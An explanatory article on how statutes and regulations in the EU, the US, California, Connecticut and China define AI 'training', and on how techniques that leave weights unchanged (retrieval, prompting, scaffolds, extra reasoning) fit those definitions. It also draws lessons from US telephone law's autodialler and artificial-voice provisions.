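# Legal definitions of AI training, tested on retrieval, in-context learning, fine-tuning and self-improving agents

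## What training is and why laws define it

Training is the process by which an artificial intelligence model gains its abilities. A program feeds the model examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce that error. Legislators have begun to regulate this process. Depending on where it operates, a company that trains a large enough model may have to publish a safety framework, assess risks, disclose information about its data, or report to a regulator. To specify which activities these duties cover, many statutes and proposals use definitions that depend on the word "training" or a closely related term.

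The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that since January 2025, gains in AI capability have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the first large training run, and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in that first run. A legal definition written with the first run in mind may therefore leave out some of what now makes AI systems more capable.

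### Weights, loss and gradient updates

A model is a formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Large language models have billions of them, but a simple model could estimate a taxi fare by multiplying the distance of the trip by a single weight, w. Suppose the weight starts at 1 and the only example to learn from is a 2-kilometre trip that cost €6. The model predicts €2, which is €4 too low.

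Training measures how bad a prediction is with a single number, the loss. A common choice is the square of the error, which here is (2 − 6)² = 16. As a function of the weight w, the loss is (2w − 6)², and its slope, the gradient, is 4(2w − 6). At w = 1 the gradient is −16. A negative gradient means that raising the weight slightly reduces the loss, so the update raises the weight by the size of the gradient times a small step factor, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, and the loop repeats.

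| Updates so far | Weight | Predicted fare | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | €2.00 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | €3.60 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 2.28 | €4.56 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 2.568 | €5.14 | 0.75 |

Every update removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, so the weight approaches 3, the fare per kilometre. Google's *Linear regression*, a course page for beginners, applies the same procedure to a model with two adjustable numbers, which settles after about 1,000 rounds. Training a language model also repeats this loop, with a gradient for every weight and text as the examples.

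Some details of the toy example matter for law. Each update takes five arithmetic operations. Engineers measure training by the total number of these floating-point operations, or FLOPs, and some laws impose duties once the total passes a set threshold. The weight also outlasts the data, so the model will still predict €5.14 after the operator deletes the record of the taxi trip. And a programmer who already knew the tariff could type 3 into the formula, changing the weight with no example, loss or gradient. It is far from obvious that anyone would call that training.

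### From pre-training to use

Developers of general-purpose models usually collect and filter data, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing the gradient updates on narrower material, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and the updates adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Fine-tuning takes a moderate amount of computation and a great deal of human labour.

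The developer then builds the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Inference, the use of a finished model, ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged.

The order of the stages is only a convention. Steps overlap, and different companies may carry out different stages. After release, developers keep a model current by fine-tuning it further, which changes its weights, and by connecting it to databases of recent facts, which doesn't. The meaning of "post-training" also varies. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means the second stage of training. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) uses it for any change to an already trained model, including changes that involve no training.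 A statute that used the word without defining it would be ambiguous between the two meanings.

### Changing behaviour without changing weights

A user who enters 3 kilometres into the taxi model instead of 2 gets a different fare from the same weight. Changing the input matters much more in a language model, because the input can hold instructions, a few worked examples or an entire manual. Engineers call it in-context learning when a model does a task better because of examples or instructions in its input. They call it retrieval when a program fetches documents and places them in the input before the model answers. Customers who reach a model only through the developer's interface can use both methods, even though they generally have no access to the weights and so cannot fine-tune it.

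Behaviour also depends on the scaffold, often called a harness, which is the code, tools, prompts and memory that let a model act as an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which the same model scored quite differently under different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, its developer's own product. *StarHarness* (2026) reports larger gains. Researchers used GPT-5.4 to evolve a scaffold for enterprise tasks, then froze it and ran other models in it. On a benchmark of IT work, GPT-5.5 rose from 50.8% to 78.7% and GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, rose from 33.1% to 79.4%, with no change to either model's weights.

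A given scaffold may not add the same number of points to every model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no scaffold led consistently on its set of hard tasks, and that the direction of the difference changed with the model. It also cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so such comparisons partly measure how well the scaffold was connected. The *StarHarness* gains held for every model its researchers tried, perhaps because they had shaped the scaffold to one kind of work. For a legal definition, it is enough that scaffolds sometimes produce large gains.

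The remaining route is to use more computation per answer. Reasoning systems generate intermediate steps before they reply, and more steps often improve their answers to hard problems. Developers train models to reason like this, but the amount of reasoning on a particular question is set when the model is used. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple technique, budget forcing, that controls how long the model s1-32B thinks. The model performs better when it thinks longer, without further training.

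The same work supplies the best argument for keeping the law's attention on pre-training. It interprets the ability to reason as already latent in the pre-trained weights, so that everything afterwards, including reinforcement learning and prompting, can only draw it out. Pre-training would then limit what the model could ever do. This is hard to test, since failing to elicit an ability is weak evidence that it was never there. If the interpretation is right, a definition aimed at the largest training run suits a duty concerned with the worst a model could ever do. It is poorly suited to a duty about what a product does in use, for example in a hospital, where the difference between 50.8% and 78.7% matters a great deal.

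### What changes, and how long the change lasts

Sorting techniques by name quickly becomes confusing, which is partly why Afdideh and colleagues built a taxonomy that describes 48 techniques along six dimensions. Two of these, mechanism and persistence, bear directly on legal definitions. Mechanism is what a technique changes, and persistence is how long the change lasts.

When techniques are grouped by mechanism, the largest category is gradient updates, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, has its own category because it produces a new model. Engineers can also change weights without gradients, by merging two models through arithmetic on their weights or by editing a stored fact with a direct calculation. Other techniques leave the weights alone and change the input, the amount of search behind an answer, or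 the model's internal signals as it runs (steering).

Changes to an AI system can last for a single request or accumulate without limit. A user's prompt clears when the request ends. Some techniques alter weights briefly and then restore them. A system prompt or document collection can stay in place, outside the weights, until someone replaces it, and this category is labeled "version-persistent" in the taxonomy. Fine-tuning changes the weights permanently, on a schedule or in response to an event, and continual learning accumulates such changes over time.

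| Technique | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement fine-tuning | Weights, by gradient updates | Until someone changes the weights again |
| Model merging | Weights, by arithmetic on existing ones | Until someone changes the weights again |
| Test-time training with rollback | Weights, by gradient updates | Until the system restores the old weights |
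| In-context learning | Input | One request or session |
| Retrieval | Input, from a stored collection | One request for the fetched text; longer for the collection |
| More reasoning per answer | Computation | One request |

Both questions are necessary because they can have different answers. Test-time training changes weights, but the change may last only a moment. A hospital that loads new clinical guidelines into a retrieval collection every quarter changes its system's advice for months without changing any weights. Afdideh and colleagues advise developers to document persistence in the weights separately from persistence in the system.

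They also show how ordinary language hides the difference. In their example, the developer of a medical AI system logs that it "fine-tuned" the model on recent hospital data and brought in new guidelines. An auditor can't tell from this whether the base weights changed, whether the change is permanent, or whether the model learned the guidelines or looks them up. The taxonomy separates the entry into a small trained add-on, attached to frozen base weights, and an updated retrieval collection.

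The taxonomy's entries describe typical uses, and it calls for classifying real deployments by what the engineers actually did. It has no row for an agent's tools and code, though "context engineering", the deliberate management of what enters the input, comes close. The two questions extend fairly easily to a scaffold, the software around the model. That software changes, and the change lasts until someone replaces the software.

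### Trigger definitions

A statute that creates a duty has to specify when the duty begins, which it does with a trigger definition. The duty applies if the facts fit that definition and not otherwise, however capable the model is. Legislators can base the trigger on quite different things.

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, regulates the use of personal data. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) explains that the law restricts processing such data without a legal basis, gives people rights to object and to request erasure, and applies to training sets. "Processing" covers both putting someone's medical record in a prompt and training on it, so the technique hardly matters.

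The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on companies that provide models "with systemic risk". Whether a company has these duties depends on the properties of its model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses this class of models alongside the "dual-use foundation models" of US Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

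Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a rule that applies to developers. It would cover a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million in the past year. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), argue for regulating companies because they see shortcomings both in rules based on models and in rules based on uses. A developer-based rule depends less on any one technique, because a covered company stays covered whichever method it uses next. ARI's version still requires one qualifying training run before it covers a company.

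Drafters find training practical to regulate because it happens before the public uses the product and, at the largest scale, needs chips and money that few companies have. Some harms may also originate in training. *Epistemic Subordination* argues that training sets a model's cultural and epistemic baseline, so rules on outputs come too late. By contrast, *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that capability can emerge from how people use a model, which a rule covering only training would not address.

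### When the words and the purpose part company

Legal theorists call a rule or definition over-inclusive when it catches cases that its purpose does not cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose does cover. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the example of a restaurant sign reading "No dogs allowed", which is presumably meant to spare the diners a nuisance. The rule is over-inclusive because it shuts out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not exclude a bear or a pig. A minimum driving age of sixteen is also both, since it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it.

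Schauer adds that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when it is drafted may later be applied to a case that nobody could have imagined. A new technique is such a case for a definition of training.

Schauer also noticed that letting the guide dog in seems to take less authority than stretching the word "dogs" to keep out the bear, partly because lawyers often presume that a legislature meant to exclude whatever it did not mention. He was cautious about this, since it depends on whether one thinks officials do more harm by overreaching or by holding back. If the pattern carries over to AI statutes, a technique that the wording does not cover will tend to stay uncovered until the legislature acts again, whereas a regulator may find it easier to excuse a company that the wording covers for no good reason.

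Officials could decide every case by the law's purpose instead of applying a definition. Schauer illustrates the choice with a police officer who is told either to ticket everyone who drives faster than 55 miles per hour or to "ensure safe driving". The second instruction can cover dangers that a speed limit leaves out, but it lets her decide what counts as safe. Similarly, a statute that covers any significant improvement to an AI system can include changes that a definition of training leaves out, but it lets the regulator decide what counts as significant.

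The test for each technique asks separately whether the law's wording covers it and whether the purpose of the duty calls for covering it. An invented statute might require anyone who trains a model on patient records to log which records went in, so that patients can find out where their information has gone. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on the records falls within both the wording and the purpose. If it puts the same records into a retrieval collection, the purpose applies just as strongly, but the word "trains" probably doesn't stretch that far, so the statute is under-inclusive. If it refits a one-weight formula for bed occupancy using only daily totals drawn from the records, the wording arguably applies but the purpose hardly does, so the statute is over-inclusive. A prompt that asks the model to rewrite the canteen menu falls outside both, so the statute correctly excludes it.

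The answer to the second part depends on the legal duty, and the technique alone doesn't settle it. Afdideh and colleagues make a similar point about retrieval, where the same architecture can have different regulatory consequences in customer support and in clinical decision support. A change that matters greatly to a duty to assess risk may be irrelevant to a duty to disclose data sources. Some statutes state their purpose, but under others readers have to infer it from what the duty requires, and careful readers may then disagree about whether a gap is a fault.

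## How laws and proposals define training

Few laws define the verb "train". The European Union instead defines "training data", the US Department of Commerce put one definition in a proposed rule and another in a footnote, and several statutes use the word without defining it. Some definitions are based on adjusting parameters, others on a process of learning or a list of activities, so the same engineering work can count as training in one jurisdiction but not in another.

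### Fitting parameters

Article 3(29) of the EU AI Act defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". Because the definition itself uses the word "training", its meaning depends on the phrase "fitting its learnable parameters". Learnable parameters are a model's weights, and fitting means adjusting them to match data, as the updates in the taxi example did. A programmer who types the known tariff into the formula isn't fitting anything, so they use no training data. An engineer who merges two models by averaging their weights also uses no training data, because averaging doesn't fit the merged model to any examples.

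Validation, testing and input data are defined separately from training data. Validation data are used to evaluate a trained system and to tune "its non-learnable parameters and its learning process". Testing data are used for an independent check before release. Input data are what a system receives or collects to produce an output. In the taxi example, the learning rate of 0.05 is a non-learnable parameter because an engineer picks it and the updates never change it. If a company tried five learning rates on a separate batch of receipts and kept the best, those receipts would be validation data.

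The AI Act is largely a product safety law, which probably explains why it classifies data by use, since an inspector has to know what each dataset was for. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, so a provider gains little by relabelling one type as another. If a high-risk system is built without trained models, only the testing data have to meet the criteria. A provider that fits parameters therefore has many more duties under the article than one that does not.

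The European Commission's original 2021 proposal ended the definition with the words "including the weights of a neural network". The final text, whose definitions have applied since February 2025, leaves them out. The change makes little difference because the weights of a neural network are learnable parameters, but it removed the only mention of a particular technology.

"Fitting" is not tied to a particular algorithm. It covers reinforcement fine-tuning as well as the taxi formula, because reinforcement fine-tuning also changes weights in response to data, namely the model's attempts and their scores. A technique that leaves the weights unchanged does no fitting, however much it improves the system.

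### Learning as a process

American drafters have tended to define training as a process, either leaving parameters out or mentioning them only as an example. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has the broadest definition. It defined training, or a training run, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The rule would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report transactions that they knew could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

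The definition of training depends on the word "learns", which the proposal left undefined. It did define machine learning, but as a set of techniques for training algorithms on data so that they perform better at a task, which makes the definitions circular. The drafters could have avoided this by mentioning weights, since the same list defines "model weight". It is hard to tell whether they meant to cover learning that leaves the weights unchanged or never considered it.

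BIS could use a loose word because other parts of the rule limited its scope. The reporting duty applied only to large models of concern. The Secretary of Commerce would set and publish the technical conditions for such models and update them as the technology advanced. BIS suggested that one condition might be the amount of computation used in pre-training. A definition based on data and computing power also suits the cloud providers that have to apply it, because they know they are selling computing power but are badly placed to know which method a customer runs on rented machines.

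The rule was only proposed, so it binds nobody, and its AI reporting duty lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The customer-identification part has a separate basis in an order from January 2021. The definition is still useful as an example of drafting meant to leave nothing out.

A similar definition is law in California. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) enforces the state's consumer privacy statute, and its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 7001(fff), a technology undergoes training when it finds hidden patterns, learns which actions to take one after another, or "is taught to generate a desired output".

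These verbs match the three usual textbook branches of machine learning. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data, reinforcement learning finds sequences of actions that earn a high score, and supervised learning works from examples of the right answer. The agency never stated this match, but in CPPA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) it wrote that other bodies' approaches had informed the wording, including those of NIST, the US standards institute, and CNIL, the French data protection regulator. If the match is intended, the definition may miss techniques outside the three branches, which would count as training only if one of the verbs also described them.

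Three examples follow the verbs, and CPPA described the list as non-exhaustive. The most familiar is adjusting an algorithm's parameters. Another, "improving the algorithm that determines how a machine-learning model learns", would cover choosing a learning rate, so California treats as training something the AI Act classes as validation. The last, "iterating the datasets fed into ADMT" (automated decisionmaking technology), is the least clear, because the dataset could be the one that shaped the system's weights or the one it consults while working. Only the first reading is obviously about training.

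The definition's history shows that a law's reach may depend little on how it defines training. The draft that CPPA (2024) proposed in March 2024 already had the same verbs and examples, but the term it defined was "train automated decisionmaking technology or artificial intelligence". The agency later shortened the term to "train" because the sections using the word already specify the technologies they concern, according to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025).

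The conditions under which training requires a risk assessment narrowed much more than the definition of training did. The draft required a business to assess the risks before it processed personal information to train any technology *capable* of certain uses, including generating deepfakes and operating large language models. The final section 7150(b)(6) applies only if the business *intends* to use the information to train technology that makes significant decisions about people (on loans, housing, education, jobs or healthcare) or that identifies or profiles them from their bodies, as facial recognition does. CPPA also narrowed the definition of "automated decisionmaking technology". The draft included tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, while the final version covers only tools used to make decisions without real human involvement.

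A retailer that fine-tunes a customer-service chatbot on ordinary order histories is training it under both versions of the definition. Under the draft, the retailer would have had to assess the privacy risks first, because the chatbot runs on a generative model. Under the final text, the training provision doesn't require an assessment unless the retailer intends the chatbot to make significant decisions by itself, such as who gets credit.

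The draft's definition of artificial intelligence described large language models as able to "learn from inputs". CPPA deleted the definition because the regulations no longer used the term. That wording could have helped someone argue that a prompt trains a model, because it used "learn", a verb from the definition of training, for something that can happen during use.

CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises objections from businesses that the key definitions were still overly broad and had no meaningful connection to privacy. The agency disagreed and adopted the rules in July 2025. The rules are in force, but a business that was already processing data for training before 2026 has until 31 December 2027 to complete its first assessment.

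BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that exporting advanced chips may require a licence when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to train AI models for parties headquartered in China or certain other countries, and that the models will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In a footnote, BIS explains that training "involves" giving a model "large quantities of data" and running optimisation algorithms that evaluate its outputs and improve its performance.

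This description is slightly inaccurate technically. In the taxi example, the loss evaluated the output, and the update that followed improved the weight. The definition is also narrower than the 2024 wording, because it requires both an optimisation algorithm and a lot of data. The data requirement is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where a developer may supply a modest set of tasks and let the model generate millions of attempts at them. It is unclear from the footnote whether those attempts count towards the "large quantities of data" the developer must feed in. The more natural reading is that they do, because they are used to update the model.

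Every activity that the statement lists depends on training, so its wording doesn't cover a data centre that only runs finished models for the same customers, although other export controls may apply. This gap matters because a model can perform better when it uses more computation per answer. The statement is guidance on existing regulations, which perhaps explains the informal word "involves". BIS nevertheless mentions civil and criminal enforcement, and it may add foreign companies to a trade blacklist, the Entity List, even if they have broken no rule.

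### Lists of activities

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish documentation about their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Under its definition, training a system "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning by the developer". The definition adds these activities to a core meaning of training that the statute never states.

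Without the list, a company could have argued that training meant only pre-training and that everything later was refinement, and so not disclosed the data used in the later stages. This matters for a disclosure law because the most sensitive data may well enter late, when a developer adapts a general model to medicine or customer support.

California courts ordinarily read "includes" as enlarging a term, so an activity missing from the list may still be training if it fits the ordinary meaning. Reinforcement fine-tuning is covered either way, because it is a form of fine-tuning. The case for counting a technique as training is weaker if it is neither listed nor obviously within the ordinary meaning, because of the presumption against unmentioned cases that Schauer described. The list therefore gives only modest help with techniques its drafters did not know about.

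China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, also describe training by listing examples. Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and take steps to improve the quality of their training data. It applies to "training data processing activities" and names two stages, pre-training and optimisation training. The second is roughly what English-speaking engineers call fine-tuning. The character 等 ("and so on") follows the two named stages. Like "includes" in California's law, it leaves the list open but gives no test for what else belongs on it.

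The Chinese measures attach duties to training, and a later article also treats it as a remedy. When a provider discovers unlawful content, Article 14 requires it to stop the content and correct the problem through measures such as optimisation training.

An ordinary example shows how these texts differ. Suppose a company has 1,000 customer letters. It fits a language model's weights to 800 of them, uses 100 to choose the learning rate, and holds back 100 for a final test. The table applies only the definitions of training and ignores the other conditions each law sets before a duty arises.

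| Definition | 800 letters for fitting | 100 letters for the learning rate | 100 letters for the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(29) | Training data | Validation data | Testing data |
| BIS, proposed cloud rule | Training | Unclear: an engineer learns from them, and perhaps the model does too | Probably not training |
| CPPA, section 7001(fff) | Training | Probably training | Probably not training |
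| California AB 2013 | Training | Training | Training |

None of these answers is a mistake. AB 2013 exists so that outsiders can find out what data went into building a system, and that includes test data. There is less reason to include test data in a definition that determines when a risk assessment is required. Problems arise when someone applies the answer from one row to another, for instance when a company tells Californian users that it "trained" on 800 letters because its European lawyers count that way.

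### Laws that leave the word alone

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" the model. This wording doesn't match the definition in Article 3(29), which a reader might naturally apply here. That definition covers "training data" for an AI *system*, while the duty covers "content" used for training a *model*. The definition dates from the 2021 proposal, which dealt with systems, and lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later in the negotiations.

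The Commission has since filled much of the gap. Its template for the summary, published in July 2025, covers every stage from pre-training to post-training, including alignment and fine-tuning. The missing definition has done little harm here because the article that uses the word also requires the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to provide a template. The Office can revise the template much faster than legislators can amend the Act, but the practical meaning of "training" is then set by a document that ranks below the law it explains.

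Connecticut has no comparable template. Since 1 July 2026 its privacy law has required companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data "for the purpose of training large language models". The law does not define "training", so the word takes its ordinary meaning. The legislature may reasonably have thought that enough for a one-line disclosure, since most companies know whether they hand customer messages to a model developer.

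In edge cases, firms doing the same thing can give different answers. Two Connecticut firms might each use customer emails to test a language model before buying it, without changing its weights. One firm's lawyers, used to AB 2013, would disclose that it trains on personal data, because they count testing as part of training. The other's, following the European usage, would say that it does not. Both notices are defensible, but a customer who compared them would conclude that only the first firm uses personal data in this way. The drafters could have defined "training" in one sentence, though they would have had some argument over its contents.

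### Self-supervision as a defining feature

Some laws also name a training method, self-supervision, when they describe the models they regulate. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, a program hides the next word of a sentence, the model predicts it, and the program measures how far the prediction was from the hidden word. Since nobody has to label the data, developers can train on enormous collections of text. When these definitions were being written, self-supervision was the most visible difference between general models and older ones that learned a single task from hand-labelled examples, so it was a convenient proxy for breadth and scale.

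Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, "generally uses self-supervision", has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copied this definition into its cloud rule.

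The items are joined by "and", so each looks like a requirement. "Generally" qualifies only the self-supervision item, and it can be read in two ways. It may mean that models of this sort usually use self-supervision, though a particular one might not, in which case the phrase is background and excludes nothing. Or it may mean that each individual model must use mostly self-supervision, in which case the proportion of self-supervision in its training matters.

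The choice between these readings matters because of reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spends four units of computation on self-supervised pre-training and six on reinforcement learning. On the second reading, the developer could argue that the model no longer "generally" uses self-supervision and is therefore outside the definition. This would be perverse, because the pre-trained model would be covered only until further training made it more capable. The definition also does not specify whether to compare computation, data or time. A court would have good reason to prefer the first reading, but a company facing expensive duties would have a strong incentive to argue for the second in court.

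The BIS draft partly addressed this problem. Its reportable models included those that meet the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model and any that "otherwise" have technical parameters of concern. The second group could have covered a model that the word "generally" excluded from the definition. Now that the order has been revoked, the problem matters mainly to drafters who want to reuse the definition.

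The European definition works better because it does not require a particular training method. Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, "including where" it is trained with a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". The words "including where" make self-supervision an example, so a model that owed its abilities mostly to reinforcement learning would also qualify if it were general enough. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists reinforcement learning among the typical training methods. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, falls outside the definition because it can do nothing else, not because of how it was trained.

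Self-supervision still has one function in EU law. Another recital states that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data through self-supervision at scale, should count as displaying significant generality. A provider whose model fits that description would struggle to deny that the rules apply. If a model was trained without self-supervision, a regulator has to show its generality some other way. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines include an indicative test for this, based on training computation and the kinds of output a model can generate. California's SB 53 does not mention self-supervision in its definition of a "foundation model," which covers models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

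## Telecommunications law: definitions tied to how equipment works

Executive Order 14110 described the models it covered partly by a training method, self-supervision. Congress did something similar with telephone equipment in the 1990s, and American judges have spent three decades dealing with the consequences. In the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, Congress defined a dialling machine by how it comes up with phone numbers. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, it divided communications services into those that only carry a customer's information and those that also do something with it. Both laws suited the equipment of their day fairly well.

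### The autodialler

Congress passed the TCPA to curb nuisance calls. The Act forbids callers to use an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialler, to call a mobile phone without the prior consent of the person called. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and for up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the rule.

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* defines an autodialler as equipment with the capacity to "store or produce" phone numbers for calling, "using a random or sequential number generator", and then to dial them.

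In 1991 the definition accurately described the machines that worried Congress. A sequential dialler could call 555-0100, then 555-0101, and carry on upwards. Because it generated numbers and needed no list of customers, it also reached pagers, unlisted numbers and emergency lines. Businesses often held blocks of consecutive numbers, so a machine counting upwards could tie up all their lines at once. These dangers came from the number generator itself, and according to the Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), they were the reason for the definition.

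Telemarketers then moved to stored lists. A predictive dialler calls numbers from a customer database and times the calls so that an employee is free when somebody answers, so it doesn't need a number generator. Most telemarketers would probably have switched without legal advice, because a list of likely buyers is worth more than arbitrary numbers. People who answer can't tell which kind of machine called them.

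The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, at first read the definition literally, then broadened its reading to cover newer equipment. In 1992 it said that speed dialling fell outside the definition because the numbers are not generated randomly or sequentially. In 2003 it ruled that predictive diallers were autodiallers because their basic function was to dial without human intervention, a phrase that does not appear in the definition. In 2015 it read "capacity" to include what a device could do after a change of software. A federal appeals court set that reading aside in 2018, in *ACA International v. FCC*, partly because any smartphone can gain new functions by downloading an app, so most American adults would have been carrying an autodialler.

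Congress raised the penalties for robocall violations in the TRACED Act of 2019 but left the definition of an autodialer unchanged. In 2020, the Congressional Research Service's *What Is An Autodialer* still described the term's meaning as a central unresolved issue. The appeals courts split three to three over whether a machine that only dials from a stored list qualifies. In *Gadelhak v. AT&T* (2020), Judge Amy Coney Barrett blamed "the awkward statutory wording, combined with changes in technology" for the difficulty of interpreting the definition.

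### Facebook v. Duguid

The case that ended the division was about login alerts rather than telemarketing. Facebook texted users when somebody tried to log in to their accounts from an unfamiliar device. Noah Duguid received these texts in 2014 although he had never had an account, possibly because his number had once belonged to somebody who had one. He sued when he couldn't make them stop. Facebook's system automatically texted stored numbers, and Duguid never claimed that it generated any.

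The case depended on whether the phrase after the comma, "using a random or sequential number generator", describes "store" as well as "produce". Facebook had used an autodialler only if the phrase describes "produce" alone, because a machine that stores numbers and dials them would then qualify. The Department of Justice (2020) filed a brief on Facebook's side, although the FCC had defended wider readings for much of the previous two decades.

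All nine justices agreed with Facebook. Justice Sotomayor, writing for eight of them, relied on a convention that a phrase at the end of a list of verbs normally applies to the whole list. She gave the example of a teacher who tells students not to "complete or check" graded homework using homework-help websites, which nobody would take as a ban on completing homework. The comma before the final phrase supported the same reading. She also noted that Duguid's reading would make virtually every modern mobile phone an autodialler, since they all store and dial numbers, and would expose ordinary people to damages for using speed dial.

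Duguid replied that people don't "store" things with a generator. The Supreme Court conceded that this sounds odd, but pointed to patents from the late 1980s for devices that used a random number generator to store numbers for later calls. Justice Alito reached the same result but doubted the majority's reasoning. He thought the homework example works only because everybody knows what teachers want. If "destroy" replaced "complete", the grammar would be the same, but nobody would conclude that students may destroy their homework by other means. He had a point, and drafters of AI statutes might take it as a warning about trailing phrases, since "generally uses self-supervision" is open to a similar argument.

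Duguid's last argument was that random number generation was a "senescent technology" and that the Court should ask whether a device can dial without human intervention. The Court answered that his quarrel was "with Congress". It accepted that the generator, and perhaps the TCPA itself, might be senescent, but held that this did not justify departing from the best reading of the text.

Soon after the decision, Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Answers the Call* predicted a profound effect on lawsuits, because many claims under the Act depend on proving that the caller used an autodialler. Some claimants then argued that ordinary marketing software works much like a device mentioned in a footnote to the opinion, which uses a random number generator to choose the order in which it calls an existing list of numbers. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), as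 did the Second Circuit in *Soliman v. Subway* (2024). Both held that the generator must produce the phone numbers themselves. In those circuits, a retailer that texts stored numbers is therefore not using an autodialler, however many it texts.

The Act's limits on recorded and artificial voices survived, as did the national do-not-call rules, and some states passed wider laws. Florida's 2021 statute dropped the number-generator requirement and covered any automated system for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. After many lawsuits, the legislature changed "or" to "and" in 2023, so that a system had to do both. Federal law has kept its 1991 terms. Wiley Rein's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) describes opt-out rules, in force since 25 November 2026, that still refer to calls made with an autodialler or an artificial or prerecorded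 voice.

The autodialler is a clear example of a definition that describes a mechanism and stops applying when the mechanism changes. The AI Act's "fitting its learnable parameters" also describes a mechanism, and like the telemarketers, developers who improve a system through its scaffold can fall outside the definition without trying to evade it. But telemarketers could drop the number generator and lose nothing, while AI developers still need a trained model under the scaffold. A definition based on fitting parameters would therefore still cover the model but miss some of what developers add to it.

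### "Artificial or prerecorded voice"

The same Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", a phrase that describes what the person on the line hears, not the caller's equipment. In *Duguid*, the Supreme Court contrasted the two provisions and noted that the voice prohibition applies whatever technology the caller uses.

This wording was tested in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February, the FCC released a declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which confirmed that the restrictions "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices". Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies*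 (2024) adds that, in the FCC's view, a caller can't avoid the restrictions by having a live agent control the voice so that the agent seems to be speaking.

The FCC barely had to stretch the Act's wording, because a cloned voice is plainly artificial. A conversational system that composes each reply in real time is arguably not "prerecorded", but the Act also covers "artificial" voices. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) argues that any viable argument must treat an AI-generated voice as artificial, so the prohibition would stand even if courts ignored the FCC's ruling. That seems right for cloned voices. Software that softens a human worker's accent during a call is a harder case, because the sound is partly synthetic but a person is talking, and a court might doubt that Congress meant to cover it.

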